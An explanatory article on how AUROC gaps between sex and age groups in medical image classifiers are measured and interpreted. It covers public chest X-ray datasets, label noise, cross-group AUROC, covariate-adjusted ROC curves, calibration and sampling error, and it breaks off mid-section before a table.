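# Sex and age gaps in medical image AI: how AUROC differences between patient groups are measured and explained

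## Image classifiers, ROC curves and patient groups

A medical image classifier is a computer program that takes an X-ray, a brain scan or some other medical image and returns a number for how likely the image is to show a disease. Researchers usually grade such a program by its AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen disease-free one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Researchers who compute it on women's images alone and then on men's, or on younger and then on older patients, often get different figures. That difference is the AUROC gap. What causes these gaps is in dispute, and some of them may be nothing but chance. (Sex here means the male or female entry in a patient's record. Some of the studies call it gender.)

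### From image to score to call

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple numerical operations. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, used DenseNet-121, a common one. The network takes in a chest X-ray as a grid of pixel brightnesses. Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer produces 14 numbers, one per disease. A sigmoid function then converts each number to a value between 0 and 1, which is the score for that disease.

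To train the network, researchers give it images with their recorded diagnoses and gradually adjust its internal weights so that scores rise for images with the disease on record and fall for the rest. They then test the network on patients who were not in the training data.

Vision-language models are a newer kind of classifier that trains on X-rays paired with their written reports and needs no list of diagnoses. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one, CheXzero, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, giving it each X-ray with a text prompt about a particular disease. The model still outputs a score, so everything below applies to it too.

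To turn a score into a diagnosis, someone has to set a decision threshold, normally the same one for all patients. Images that score at or above it count as positive.

### An ROC curve from ten images

Suppose a classifier has scored ten chest X-rays for one disease, five from women and five from men. The numbers are invented.

| Score | Patient | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | man | yes |
| 0.90 | woman | yes |
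| 0.80 | man | yes |
| 0.70 | woman | no |
| 0.60 | man | yes |
| 0.55 | man | no |
| 0.45 | woman | yes |
| 0.30 | woman | no |
| 0.20 | man | no |
| 0.10 | woman | no |

The prevalence, or share of images that show the disease, is 5 in 10. At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier calls six images in the table positive. These include four of the five diseased images, so the sensitivity (the share of diseased images that the classifier calls positive) is 4/5, or 0.8. The other two positives are among the five disease-free images, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 2/5, or 0.4.

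Each threshold gives an FPR and a sensitivity, and the ROC curve plots all these pairs, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the sensitivity on the vertical one. The curve starts at a threshold above 0.95, where no image is positive and both rates are 0. As the threshold drops past each image in turn, the curve moves up by a fifth if the image is diseased and right by a fifth if it is disease-free. Going down the table, the moves are up, up, up, right, up, right, up, right, right, right. The curve ends in the top right corner, where every image is positive.

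The five moves to the right cut the area under the curve into five columns, each 0.2 wide. Their heights are 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.2 × 4.4 = 0.88.

Counting pairs of images gives the same number without a curve. Matching each of the five diseased images with each of the five disease-free ones makes 25 pairs, and the count is of those in which the diseased image has the higher score. The diseased images at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 score higher than all five disease-free images, which gives 15 pairs. The one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.45 scores higher than three. The total is 22 of 25, or 0.88.

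The match is no accident. The height of a column is the share of diseased images that score above the disease-free image that produced the column. Each correctly ordered pair therefore adds one tile of 0.2 by 0.2 to the area, and 22 tiles of 0.04 make 0.88. In general:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (diseased images × disease-free images)

Only the order of the scores enters. If the classifier gave every image half its present score, the AUROC would stay at 0.88.

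### Women and men apart

A subgroup AUROC is the same count using only that group's images. Two of the five women have the disease (a prevalence of 40%), which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. Five are in the right order. The sixth is not, because a disease-free woman scored 0.70 and a diseased woman only 0.45. The women's AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Three of the five men have the disease (60%), which also gives six pairs, all in the right order, so the men's AUROC is 1.0. The AUROC gap is 0.17, and all of it comes from the one misordered pair of women. The remaining 13 of the 25 pairs each compare a woman with a man and count only towards the overall AUROC.

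Gaps in sensitivity behave differently, because they depend on the threshold. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold with the largest Youden's J, which is the sensitivity minus the FPR. On the ten images three thresholds tie for the largest J, at 0.6 each:

| Threshold | Women's sensitivity | Men's sensitivity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 17 points |
| 0.60 | 1/2 | 3/3 | 50 points |
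| 0.45 | 2/2 | 3/3 | none |

So the same classifier can have a large sensitivity gap, a small one or none, depending on which of three equally good thresholds is used. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used another rule, taking the threshold with the highest F1, a kind of average of the sensitivity and the share of positive calls that are right. For the ten images, that threshold is 0.45, where there is no sensitivity gap. The AUROC gap is 0.17 whichever threshold is used, which is a good reason to compare groups by AUROC.

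AUROC does not measure the errors a hospital would get at the threshold it uses. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) press this objection in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, and one of their results supports it. They trained a network on X-rays from an American hospital and tested it on X-rays from a Spanish one without changing the thresholds. Averaged over six labels, the AUROC was 0.88, but the false positive rate was about 0.82.

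### The chest X-ray collections

Nearly all the chest X-ray studies draw on a few public collections, each from one hospital. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with eight disease labels. They soon extended the labels to 14, hence the name ChestX-ray14. Three 2019 papers introduced collections of the same name: *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues), *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues) and *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues), which is Spanish. The shares of women below are calculated from the image counts that Yang and colleagues give.

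| Collection | Hospital | Images | Patients | Images per patient | Women's share of images | Demographic fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda | 112,120 | 30,805 | 3.6 | 44% | age, sex |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 224,316 | 65,240 | 3.4 | 41% | age, sex, race and others |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 377,110 | 65,379 | 5.8 | 48% | age, sex, race, insurance |
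| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante | 160,868 | 67,625 | 2.4 | 50% | age, sex |

The last column needs explanation for CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had only age and sex for CheXpert in 2020, but the enlarged version that Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) released in *CheXpert Plus* also lists race, ethnicity, insurance and body mass index. Rafferty and Rajan state that MIMIC-CXR has no age or sex data, yet Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both report results for it by age and sex. These fields are probably in separate hospital patient records that researchers have to link to the images.

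The collections differ more in age than in sex. Patients over 80 account for 23% of the images in PadChest but only 1% in the NIH collection, or about a thousand images across all labels. Disease prevalence also varies with age. According to *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), 63% of MIMIC-CXR images of patients aged 18 to 40 carry the label "No Finding", compared with 23% for patients over 80. The figures are 37% for men and 43% for women.

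Chest X-rays also differ in view. For a standard frontal X-ray, the patient stands and the beam enters through the back (posteroanterior, or PA). Patients too ill to stand get an anteroposterior (AP) image, often from a mobile machine at the bedside. Portable AP examinations make up a third of the images in MIMIC-CXR. The heart looks larger on an AP image, and Bustos and colleagues warn that a classifier can wrongly label this as an enlarged heart. If one group of patients has more AP images than another, the view is a confounder, something that differs between the groups and also affects performance.

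The networks of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84 on the three American collections, which is a guide to what is normal on this material. AUROCs for single diseases varied far more, from 0.72 for infiltration to 0.98 for hernia in the NIH collection. Rafferty and Rajan's best networks reached 0.85 to 0.94 on six labels when training and test images came from the same hospital.

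### How the labels came about

For almost all of these images, software extracted the disease label from the report a radiologist wrote during ordinary care, and nobody re-examined the image to assign the label.

Irvin and colleagues' labeller works in three steps. It first searches the summary section of the report for phrases from a list that radiologists drew up. It then classifies each match as positive, negative or uncertain, using rules about the surrounding grammar. Finally, it combines the matches into one label for each of 14 observations and leaves blank any observation not mentioned in the report. In their sample report, "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" produces a negative label for both conditions, old rib fractures produce a positive label for fracture, and a lung pattern that might come from an infection produces an uncertain label for pneumonia. MIMIC-CXR labels come from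 the same software. Wang and colleagues built a similar rule-based system for the NIH images. For PadChest, physicians labelled 27,593 reports by hand, about a quarter of the total, and a neural network trained on those reports labelled the rest.

In CheXpert, 12.8% of examinations are uncertain for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), compared with 6.8% that are positive. Larrazabal et al. and Seyyed-Kalantari et al. both counted uncertain cases as negative, so their "disease-free" images include many that the radiologist had doubts about.

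Two studies suggest different reasons for errors in the labels. Chambon and colleagues found that the CheXpert labeller had an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, when compared with radiologists who read the same reports, but 0.35 when compared with radiologists who looked at the images. This suggests that the software labels the reports accurately but the reports are a poor guide to the images. Rafferty and Rajan showed two radiologists 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. For 64 of the 70 disputed CheXpert images, the written report supported the radiologist rather than the label, which suggests that the software misread the reports.

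The two findings are hard to reconcile. They may differ partly because Rafferty and Rajan took 20 images for each of six labels, so rare diseases weigh much more in their sample than in the collection. Both samples are small, and neither check breaks the errors down by sex or age, which would help explain a gap between patient groups. Still, both checks found a substantial error rate in the test labels.

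This kind of label noise can affect several images at once, because one report can cover more than one image, usually a frontal and a side view, and each gets the report's label even if the finding is visible in only one. Many patients also return for more imaging, and one PadChest patient has 119 images. Images of the same person are not independent evidence, so researchers normally keep all of a patient's images together, in either the training data or the test data.

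Studies of brain scans mostly use the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American project that has followed older volunteers since the mid-2000s with repeated MRI scans and memory tests. Clinicians diagnose the volunteers by examining them, so the labels do not contain errors from extracting diagnoses from radiology reports.

### Three explanations of a gap

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) discusses competing explanations for AUROC gaps between patient groups. The training data may contain too few images of the group with the lower AUROC, so that the network fits the other group better. The disease may be harder to see in that group, for instance because breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs in X-rays of women. Or the test data may cause the gap, because one group has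 more wrong labels or because the groups differ in something besides sex or age, such as the X-ray view.

More than one of these explanations can hold at once, and the gap alone does not show which ones apply. In the misordered pair among the ten images, the woman labelled disease-free scored 0.70 and the diseased woman scored 0.45. The network may have had too few images of women to train on, breast tissue may have hidden the disease in the woman at 0.45, or the woman at 0.70 may have the disease and the software extracted the wrong label from her report. If correcting her label is all that is needed, all six pairs of women are then in the right order, the women's AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1.0, and the gap disappears with no change to the classifier.

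## What the mathematics says an AUROC gap measures

The AUROC of a patient group depends on how much the scores of its diseased images overlap with the scores of its disease-free ones. Less overlap means a higher AUROC, so an AUROC gap is a difference in overlap between groups. Sometimes the gap measures how much worse the classifier is for one group, but a classifier can have very unequal errors between groups without an AUROC gap, or a gap even though it does equally well on similar cases.

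### Versions of the gap

The simplest AUROC gap is a signed difference, such as the women's AUROC minus the men's, where the sign shows which group has the lower AUROC. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use the absolute difference. For more than two groups, the gap is usually the highest subgroup AUROC minus the lowest. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of methods for making medical image classifiers fairer, uses this gap and also reports the lowest subgroup AUROC, called the worst-group AUROC. *FairMedFM* (2024) uses an "equity-scaled" AUROC, which is the average AUROC divided by one plus the standard deviation of the subgroup AUROCs.

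These versions can disagree about which classifier is best. Here are three invented ones:

| Classifier | Women's AUROC | Men's AUROC | Women minus men | Worst group | Equity-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.95 | −0.11 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Classifier B has the smallest gap but performs worst of the three for both women and men. Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) call this problem "levelling down" in *FairTune*, and in most of their experiments they optimise the performance of the worst-off group instead. Classifier C is the best of the three by that standard, even though it has the widest gap in the table.

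When the gap is the highest group AUROC minus the lowest, adding another group can widen it but never narrow it, so a gap across four age bands is not comparable with a gap between two sexes. Chance alone also pushes it above zero. The result also depends on what researchers average before subtracting. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models with Finely-Controllable Synthetic Data* (2025) averages the AUROC over eight disease labels within each group, then subtracts. If women's AUROC is 0.05 lower than men's for one disease and 0.05 higher for another, the two differences cancel in the average. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that design choices like these influence the results and the conclusions people can draw from them.

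### Why prevalence drops out

*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) gives the usual reasons for making the AUROC gap the main measure of fairness: it does not depend on a single decision threshold, and disease prevalence may differ between the groups.

Prevalence alone does not affect the AUROC, because sensitivity uses only the diseased images and the false positive rate (FPR) only the disease-free ones. For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, tested on 100 diseased and 900 disease-free X-rays, makes 260 positive calls, of which 80 (31%) are right. If 800 of the disease-free X-rays are removed at random, prevalence rises from 10% to 50% and the share of positive calls that are right rises to 80%, but apart from sampling error the sensitivity and the FPR stay the same. This holds at every threshold, so the ROC curve and the AUROC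 also stay the same.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, puts this in causal terms. In diagnosis, the disease produces the signs from which a model predicts it. If a hospital sees more cases of a disease, more of its patients have the signs, but the signs themselves look the same. He simulated a diagnostic model in three settings with prevalences of 20%, 33% and 50%. The AUROC held steady across them, while the predicted probabilities fitted only the setting that supplied the training data. Real evidence for the diagnostic half of his theory is thin: his data on cardiovascular models include 1,170 validation studies, and only 16 of them concern diagnostic models.

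The word "alone" matters here. A group with more disease may also have more advanced disease, or more of other diseases, and those differences do change the AUROC. (van Amsterdam calls a change in prevalence a shift in "case mix". The term has a wider meaning here, covering severity, other illnesses and how the images were taken.)

### Equal AUROCs with unequal errors

Suppose a classifier's scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. Among men, disease-free images average 0 and diseased images average 2. Women's scores are all 0.5 higher. (These are the network's raw outputs before the sigmoid function turns them into values between 0 and 1, which does not affect their order.) For normal scores the AUROC has a simple formula:

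AUROC = Φ( (mean of diseased − mean of disease-free) ÷ √(sum of the two variances) )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. For men this gives Φ(2 ÷ √2) = 0.92. For women the difference in means is also 2, so the answer is the same. With a decision threshold of 1 for everybody, the error rates are another matter:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.93 |
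| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Out of 1,000 patients of each sex without the disease, the classifier raises a false alarm for 309 women and 159 men. Out of 1,000 patients of each sex with the disease, it misses 67 women and 159 men. Which sex is worse off depends on whether a false alarm or a missed disease does more harm, and the AUROC gap, which is zero here, does not measure either harm.

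Women and men have the same ROC curve in this example, but the shared threshold puts them at different points on it. Raising the women's threshold to 1.5 would give them the same rates as the men, without retraining. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues found much the same pattern between race groups in real chest X-ray classifiers (*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, 2026). A shift in scores between hospitals would also explain how Rafferty and Rajan's network could keep a high AUROC in Spain despite its very high false positive rate.

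### Pairs that cross groups

Subgroup AUROCs miss the shift because they never compare a woman with a man. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, propose a measure that does, the cross-group AUROC or xAUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image from one group scores above a randomly chosen disease-free image from the other. Two groups have two xAUCs, and the normal formula works for both:

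- diseased woman above disease-free man: Φ((2.5 − 0) ÷ √2) = 0.96
- diseased man above disease-free woman: Φ((2 − 0.5) ÷ √2) = 0.86

This would matter if a radiology department used the scores to decide which X-rays to read first. A man with the disease would wait behind a given woman without it 14% of the time, while a woman with the disease would wait behind a given man without it 4% of the time.

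The two xAUCs and the two subgroup AUROCs together make up the overall AUROC. Each counts in proportion to its share of the pairs:

overall AUROC = d<sub>w</sub>h<sub>w</sub> AUROC<sub>w</sub> + d<sub>m</sub>h<sub>m</sub> AUROC<sub>m</sub> + d<sub>w</sub>h<sub>m</sub> xAUC<sub>w,m</sub> + d<sub>m</sub>h<sub>w</sub> xAUC<sub>m,w</sub>

Here d<sub>w</sub> and d<sub>m</sub> are the women's and men's shares of the diseased images, h<sub>w</sub> and h<sub>m</sub> are their shares of the disease-free images, and the first letter after xAUC marks the sex of the diseased patient. For the ten X-rays scored earlier, 5 of the 6 pairs of women and all 6 pairs of men were in the right order. Of the 13 mixed pairs, 3 of the 4 with a diseased woman and 8 of the 9 with a diseased man were in the right order. In total, 22 of the 25 pairs were in the right order, which gives the overall AUROC of 0.88.

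With the shifted scores and equal numbers of women and men, the overall AUROC depends heavily on who has the disease:

| Women's prevalence | Men's prevalence | Women's AUROC | Men's AUROC | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The overall AUROC can lie above or below both subgroup AUROCs, so it is not an average of them. Comparing a group's AUROC with the overall AUROC can therefore suggest a gap between the groups where none exists.

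Kallus and Zhou found the same effect in real data. They trained a logistic regression model on 4,658 people from the Framingham heart study to predict coronary heart disease within ten years. The AUROC was 0.768 for both women and men. Yet a man who developed the disease scored above a woman who did not with probability 0.795, while a woman who developed it scored above a man who did not with probability 0.737. Women's scores were lower overall. Rescaling one group's scores brought these probabilities, the two xAUCs, to about 0.76 and hardly changed the overall AUROC.

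On this basis, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) warn in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* that comparing AUROCs across groups can mislead, and they extend the xAUC to more than two groups. The xAUCs should not necessarily be equal, because if men in the study really had more heart disease, an accurate risk score would tend to be higher for men. Kallus and Zhou suggest using the xAUC to find possible problems, which seems the right use for it.

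### Mild and severe cases

A gap can also appear when the classifier does equally well on similar cases from both groups. Suppose that in both groups, disease-free images score 0 on average, images with mild disease 1 and images with severe disease 3, again with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier then ranks mild cases above disease-free images with an AUROC of 0.76 and severe cases with an AUROC of 0.98 in either group.

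The only difference is that half of the diseased patients in one group have mild disease, compared with 80% in the other. A subgroup AUROC is an average over the group's diseased images, so:

- 50% mild: 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.87
- 80% mild: 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.80

The gap of 0.07 would look alarming in an audit. It comes from the mix of patients in the test data, so adding more training images of the second group would not necessarily close it.

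The mix of disease-free images also affects AUROC, because other illnesses can look like the disease in question and raise the scores of patients who don't have it. Suppose two groups have only severe cases, but half the disease-free patients in one group have another lung condition and an average score of 1. Severe cases outrank those patients with probability 0.92 and the other disease-free patients with probability 0.98, so that group's AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.95. This matters for comparisons by age because most MIMIC-CXR images of patients over 80 show some finding, so an older patient's "disease-free" image probably shows something else.

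Case mix can also hide a real difference. If the classifier had an AUROC of only 0.70 on mild cases and 0.90 on severe ones in the group with 50% mild disease, that group's overall AUROC would be 0.80, and the gap would disappear. An audit of subgroup AUROCs would then not detect that the classifier is worse for these patients than for patients in the other group with the same severity of disease.

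Case mix explains the gap, but the classifier would still leave a larger share of diseased patients undiagnosed in the group with more mild cases. At a threshold of 1, with the original scores, it would miss 40% of diseased patients in that group and 26% in the other.

### Covariate-adjusted ROC curves

Biostatisticians dealt with a version of this problem years before medical image classifiers became common. They use the term "covariate" for a characteristic of the patient or the examination that may affect a test result. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) uses the blood test for prostate cancer as an example. Men with the cancer tend to be older, and older men tend to have higher levels of the protein that the test measures. An ROC curve drawn from men of all ages therefore overstates the test's accuracy,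 because it partly reflects the age difference between men with and without the cancer.

With chest X-rays, the view could play the part of age. Suppose a network separates diseased from disease-free images by 2 points in every view but scores all bedside (AP) images 1 point higher. All the men have standard (PA) images, so their AUROC is 0.92. The women's AUROC depends on who gets a bedside image:

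| Women's bedside images | Women's AUROC | Women's AUROC within each view |
|---|---|---|
| half of diseased, half of disease-free | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 80% of diseased, 20% of disease-free | 0.95 | 0.92 |

In the first row, the view adds noise to the women's ranking. In the second, the view is correlated with the disease and makes the ranking look better than it is. The gap between women and men changes sign between the rows, even though the network separates diseased from disease-free images equally well in both sexes within each view.

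To draw a covariate-adjusted ROC curve, a researcher first picks a false positive rate, say 10%, and finds the threshold that produces it among the disease-free images of each view separately. Each diseased image then faces the threshold for its own view, and the share that passes is the adjusted sensitivity. Repeating this for every false positive rate gives the curve. As a formula, with z for the view and t for the false positive rate:

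adjusted ROC(t) = Σ<sub>z</sub> (share of diseased images with view z) × ROC<sub>z</sub>(t)

Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, interpret the area under the covariate-adjusted ROC curve as the probability that a diseased case scores higher than a disease-free one with the same covariate value. In the X-ray example, this area is 0.92 for women and men in both rows, so the gap disappears.

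If the network is better at one view than another, two groups with different shares of each view among their diseased images would still get different adjusted curves, because the formula weights each view by its share. In that case it makes more sense to report a curve for each view, or to use the same weights for both groups. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) recommends the adjusted curve for covariates that move the scores without changing the accuracy.

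Severity needs a different method, because a disease-free image has no severity to match. Janes and colleagues handle it with ROC regression, which lets the curve itself depend on covariates:

ROC(t) = Φ( α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub>Φ<sup>−1</sup>(t) + α<sub>2</sub>Z )

If Z is 0 for mild disease and 1 for severe, the scores in the mild-and-severe example give α<sub>0</sub> = 1, α<sub>1</sub> = 1 and α<sub>2</sub> = 2. If a term for patient group is added, its coefficient is zero, which is correct because severity accounts for the whole gap. Janes and colleagues tried the method on a hearing test for young children, with age as the covariate. The test seemed more accurate in older children, but the estimate for age was 0.045 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.100, so the difference could have been due to chance.

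For chest X-rays, the main obstacle is that public datasets label whether a finding is present but don't systematically record how severe it is. Researchers can adjust for age, and often for view, but a difference in severity between women and men would still affect the AUROC gap.

### Why the best possible model can have a gap

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) conclude that even an ideal model, one that always gives the true probability of disease for a patient with the recorded features, will usually perform differently across groups. They assume unlimited data, correct labels, a test set that represents the patients, and a setting in which the goal is accurate prediction for every group. Because performance usually differs even under these conditions, they conclude that equal performance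 is an unreliable measure of fairness.

Their reasoning starts from causal assumptions about how groups differ. The table gives the four simple cases. The last column applies them to AUROC.

| Assumption | What differs between groups | What is the same | Equal subgroup AUROCs from an ideal model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | features | risk for given features | not in general |
| Outcome shift | risk for given features | features | not in general |
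| Label shift | prevalence | features of the diseased and of the disease-free | yes |
| Presentation shift | features of the diseased or disease-free | prevalence | not in general |

In covariate and outcome shift, the features help cause the outcome, as cholesterol helps cause heart attacks. In label and presentation shift, the disease causes the features, which is the natural way to think about an X-ray.

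Under label shift, accuracy and the share of positive calls that are correct differ between groups, but AUROC does not. However, label shift requires that diseased women's images look just like diseased men's, and disease-free women's just like disease-free men's. That is plainly false for chest X-rays, where breast tissue is visible. Presentation shift, perhaps along with a difference in prevalence, is more realistic. Under presentation shift, breast tissue may hide disease in women, or disease severity may differ between the sexes, and the causal diagram is the same in both cases.

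Pfohl and colleagues propose a "controlled evaluation" as an alternative. A researcher picks a variable that might explain the gap, reweights the whole test population so that this variable has the same distribution as in one group, and compares that group with the reweighted population. Suppose the two groups each have ten diseased patients, some with mild disease and some with severe disease. The group with more mild disease has 8 of the 13 mild cases and 2 of the 7 severe ones. Each mild case therefore gets a weight of 8/13 and each severe case a weight of 2/7, so that mild cases make up 80% of the diseased population, as they do in the group. Before the reweighting, the population's AUROC is 0.84 and the group's is 0.80. Afterwards both are 0.80, so severity explains the difference.

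They tested the method on simulated data and on US census records, where the models predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 or had public health insurance. The recorded features explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups for income, but generally not for insurance. Adding a person's group to the model's inputs improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group.

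This reweighting is not straightforward to apply to images. The most thorough control would be for everything in the image. But if the image reveals the patient's sex, the reweighting compares women almost entirely with women and will appear to explain any gap, a special case that Pfohl and colleagues describe. A researcher working with X-rays would have to control for something narrower, such as view, age or severity.

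A more serious weakness, which they also acknowledge, is that the method may fail to distinguish a badly fitted model from an unavoidable difference. A model that does poorly on certain kinds of image because its training data contained few of them can still pass the test, as long as it does equally poorly on them in every group. Too little training data is one of the main disputed explanations for AUROC gaps, so the test can miss the problem an auditor is looking for.

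The method also needs a representative test set. If diagnosis affects which patients enter the data, and does so differently for women and men, even an ideal model for the recorded data can be wrong for the patients it is meant for. Neither subgroup AUROCs nor a controlled evaluation would reveal this problem without assumptions about how patients were selected.

Unequal testing can similarly distort labels. Chang and colleagues studied records that count untested patients as disease-free. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same risk, more of that group's sick patients are wrongly labeled disease-free, and a model trained on those labels can develop a gap in both subgroup AUROC and xAUC. Unequal testing produces no gap when the two groups have the same features and the same risk for given features, because the model can't tell the groups apart.

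Pfohl and colleagues show that the presence or absence of an AUROC gap is not enough to conclude whether a model is fair. Their argument does not settle whether any particular gap is harmless. Determining that requires identifying the difference between the groups and measuring it.

### What calibration adds

A classifier is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so 30% of the images with a score of 0.3 show the disease. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it uses only the order of the scores. Checking calibration by group shows whether the same score means the same risk for women and men. Pfohl and colleagues call this property sufficiency, and an ideal model that takes the patient's group into account always has it.

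The check shows whether the 0.5 upward shift in women's scores is an error. If prevalence is 50% in both sexes, a raw score of 1 means a 50% chance of disease for a man but only 27% for a woman. The shift is then an error, because it overstates women's risk compared with men's. If prevalence is 50% in men and 73% in women, an accurate risk score should have this shift, because a score of 1 means a 50% chance of disease for both sexes, and every other score also means the same risk for both.

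In both cases the AUROCs are 0.92, the xAUCs are 0.96 and 0.86, and the false positive rates at a threshold of 1 are 0.16 and 0.31. The two cases differ only in calibration. They also show that when prevalence differs between groups, scores that correspond to the same risk in each group will generally produce unequal error rates at a shared threshold.

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah measure differences in calibration by fitting one curve of actual risk against score for all patients and another for a patient group, then averaging the squared difference between the two curves.

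Calibration can't replace AUROC, however. Suppose a program ignores the image and assigns each patient a risk equal to the disease prevalence for their sex. It is perfectly calibrated in both groups but has an AUROC of 0.5 in each, so it is useless for diagnosis.

### The case for reporting AUROC gaps

The best argument for using the AUROC gap is that changing the threshold cannot remove it, and neither can rescaling that preserves the order of scores within each group. If women's scores run too high, a hospital can recalibrate them or set another threshold. Neither step will help if the scores of women with and without the disease overlap more than men's do. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that a difference in ranking calls for a better model, while a difference in error rates at a shared threshold may need only a different threshold. In the mild-and-severe example, however, a gap might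 remain even with a better model, because mild disease could still be harder to detect.

Error rates depend on a threshold, and because most published classifiers are not in use, researchers have to pick the threshold by formula. The AUROC gap doesn't require a threshold, so it is easier to compare across hospitals and studies.

Tests of *OphMAE* (2026), a model for diagnosing eye diseases, support reporting the AUROC gap together with other measures. The ratios of AUROC between patient groups were generally closer to 1 than the ratios of measures that depend on a threshold, so a reader who saw only the AUROCs would have missed most of the differences between groups. Error rates alone would not have shown whether a new threshold might fix those differences.

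## Telling an AUROC gap from chance

A classifier's true AUROC for women is the value it would reach on an unlimited supply of women's images. A test set contains only a sample of those images, so the AUROC measured on it is an estimate. Even if the classifier ranks women's and men's images equally well, the estimates for the two groups will almost never match, because one group's sample will happen to include more hard cases. Every measured AUROC gap therefore partly reflects chance, and a small test set can produce a large gap by chance alone.

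### How uncertain one AUROC is

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for it that needs only the AUROC (A), the number of diseased images (n<sub>d</sub>) and the number of disease-free images (n<sub>h</sub>):

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n<sub>d</sub> − 1)(Q<sub>1</sub> − A²) + (n<sub>h</sub> − 1)(Q<sub>2</sub> − A²) ] ÷ (n<sub>d</sub> × n<sub>h</sub>)

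Q<sub>1</sub> is the probability that two randomly chosen diseased images both score above one disease-free image, and Q<sub>2</sub> is the probability that one diseased image scores above two disease-free ones. Both depend on the shape of the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that the shape has little effect on them for a given AUROC (A), so they use Q<sub>1</sub> = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q<sub>2</sub> = 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

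For an AUROC of 0.85 with 50 diseased and 450 disease-free images:

- Q<sub>1</sub> = 0.85 ÷ 1.15 = 0.739, Q<sub>2</sub> = 1.445 ÷ 1.85 = 0.781 and A² = 0.7225
- the sum in the brackets is 0.13 + 0.81 + 26.30 = 27.25
- SE² = 27.25 ÷ 22,500 = 0.00121, so the standard error is 0.035

The 22,500 pairs are much weaker evidence than 22,500 independent pairs, which would give a standard error of 0.002. Each diseased image appears in 450 pairs, and one faint lesion with a low score can put most of those pairs in the wrong order.

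Nearly all of the uncertainty here comes from having only 50 diseased images. Ten times as many disease-free images would lower the standard error only to 0.034, while 50 more diseased images would lower it to 0.025. The shortage of diseased images is a particular problem for comparisons by age. The NIH dataset has only about a thousand images of patients over 80, so for a disease that shows in 5% of them, the standard error is about 0.035 even if a researcher tests on every image.

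For two separate groups of this size, the squared standard errors add up, and the difference has a standard error of √(0.00121 + 0.00121) = 0.049. About 95% of measured differences will fall within twice that, or 0.10 either way, of the true one. With no true difference at all, almost a third of such test sets would show a gap of more than 0.05. (For the five women among the ten invented X-rays, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.2.)

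### Highest minus lowest

A signed difference between women and men is at least right on average, since chance pushes it up as often as down. The highest subgroup AUROC minus the lowest can't be negative, so chance errors don't cancel and the measured gap is on average larger than the true one. The table shows what chance alone produces when every group has a true AUROC of 0.85, with 50 diseased and 450 disease-free images:

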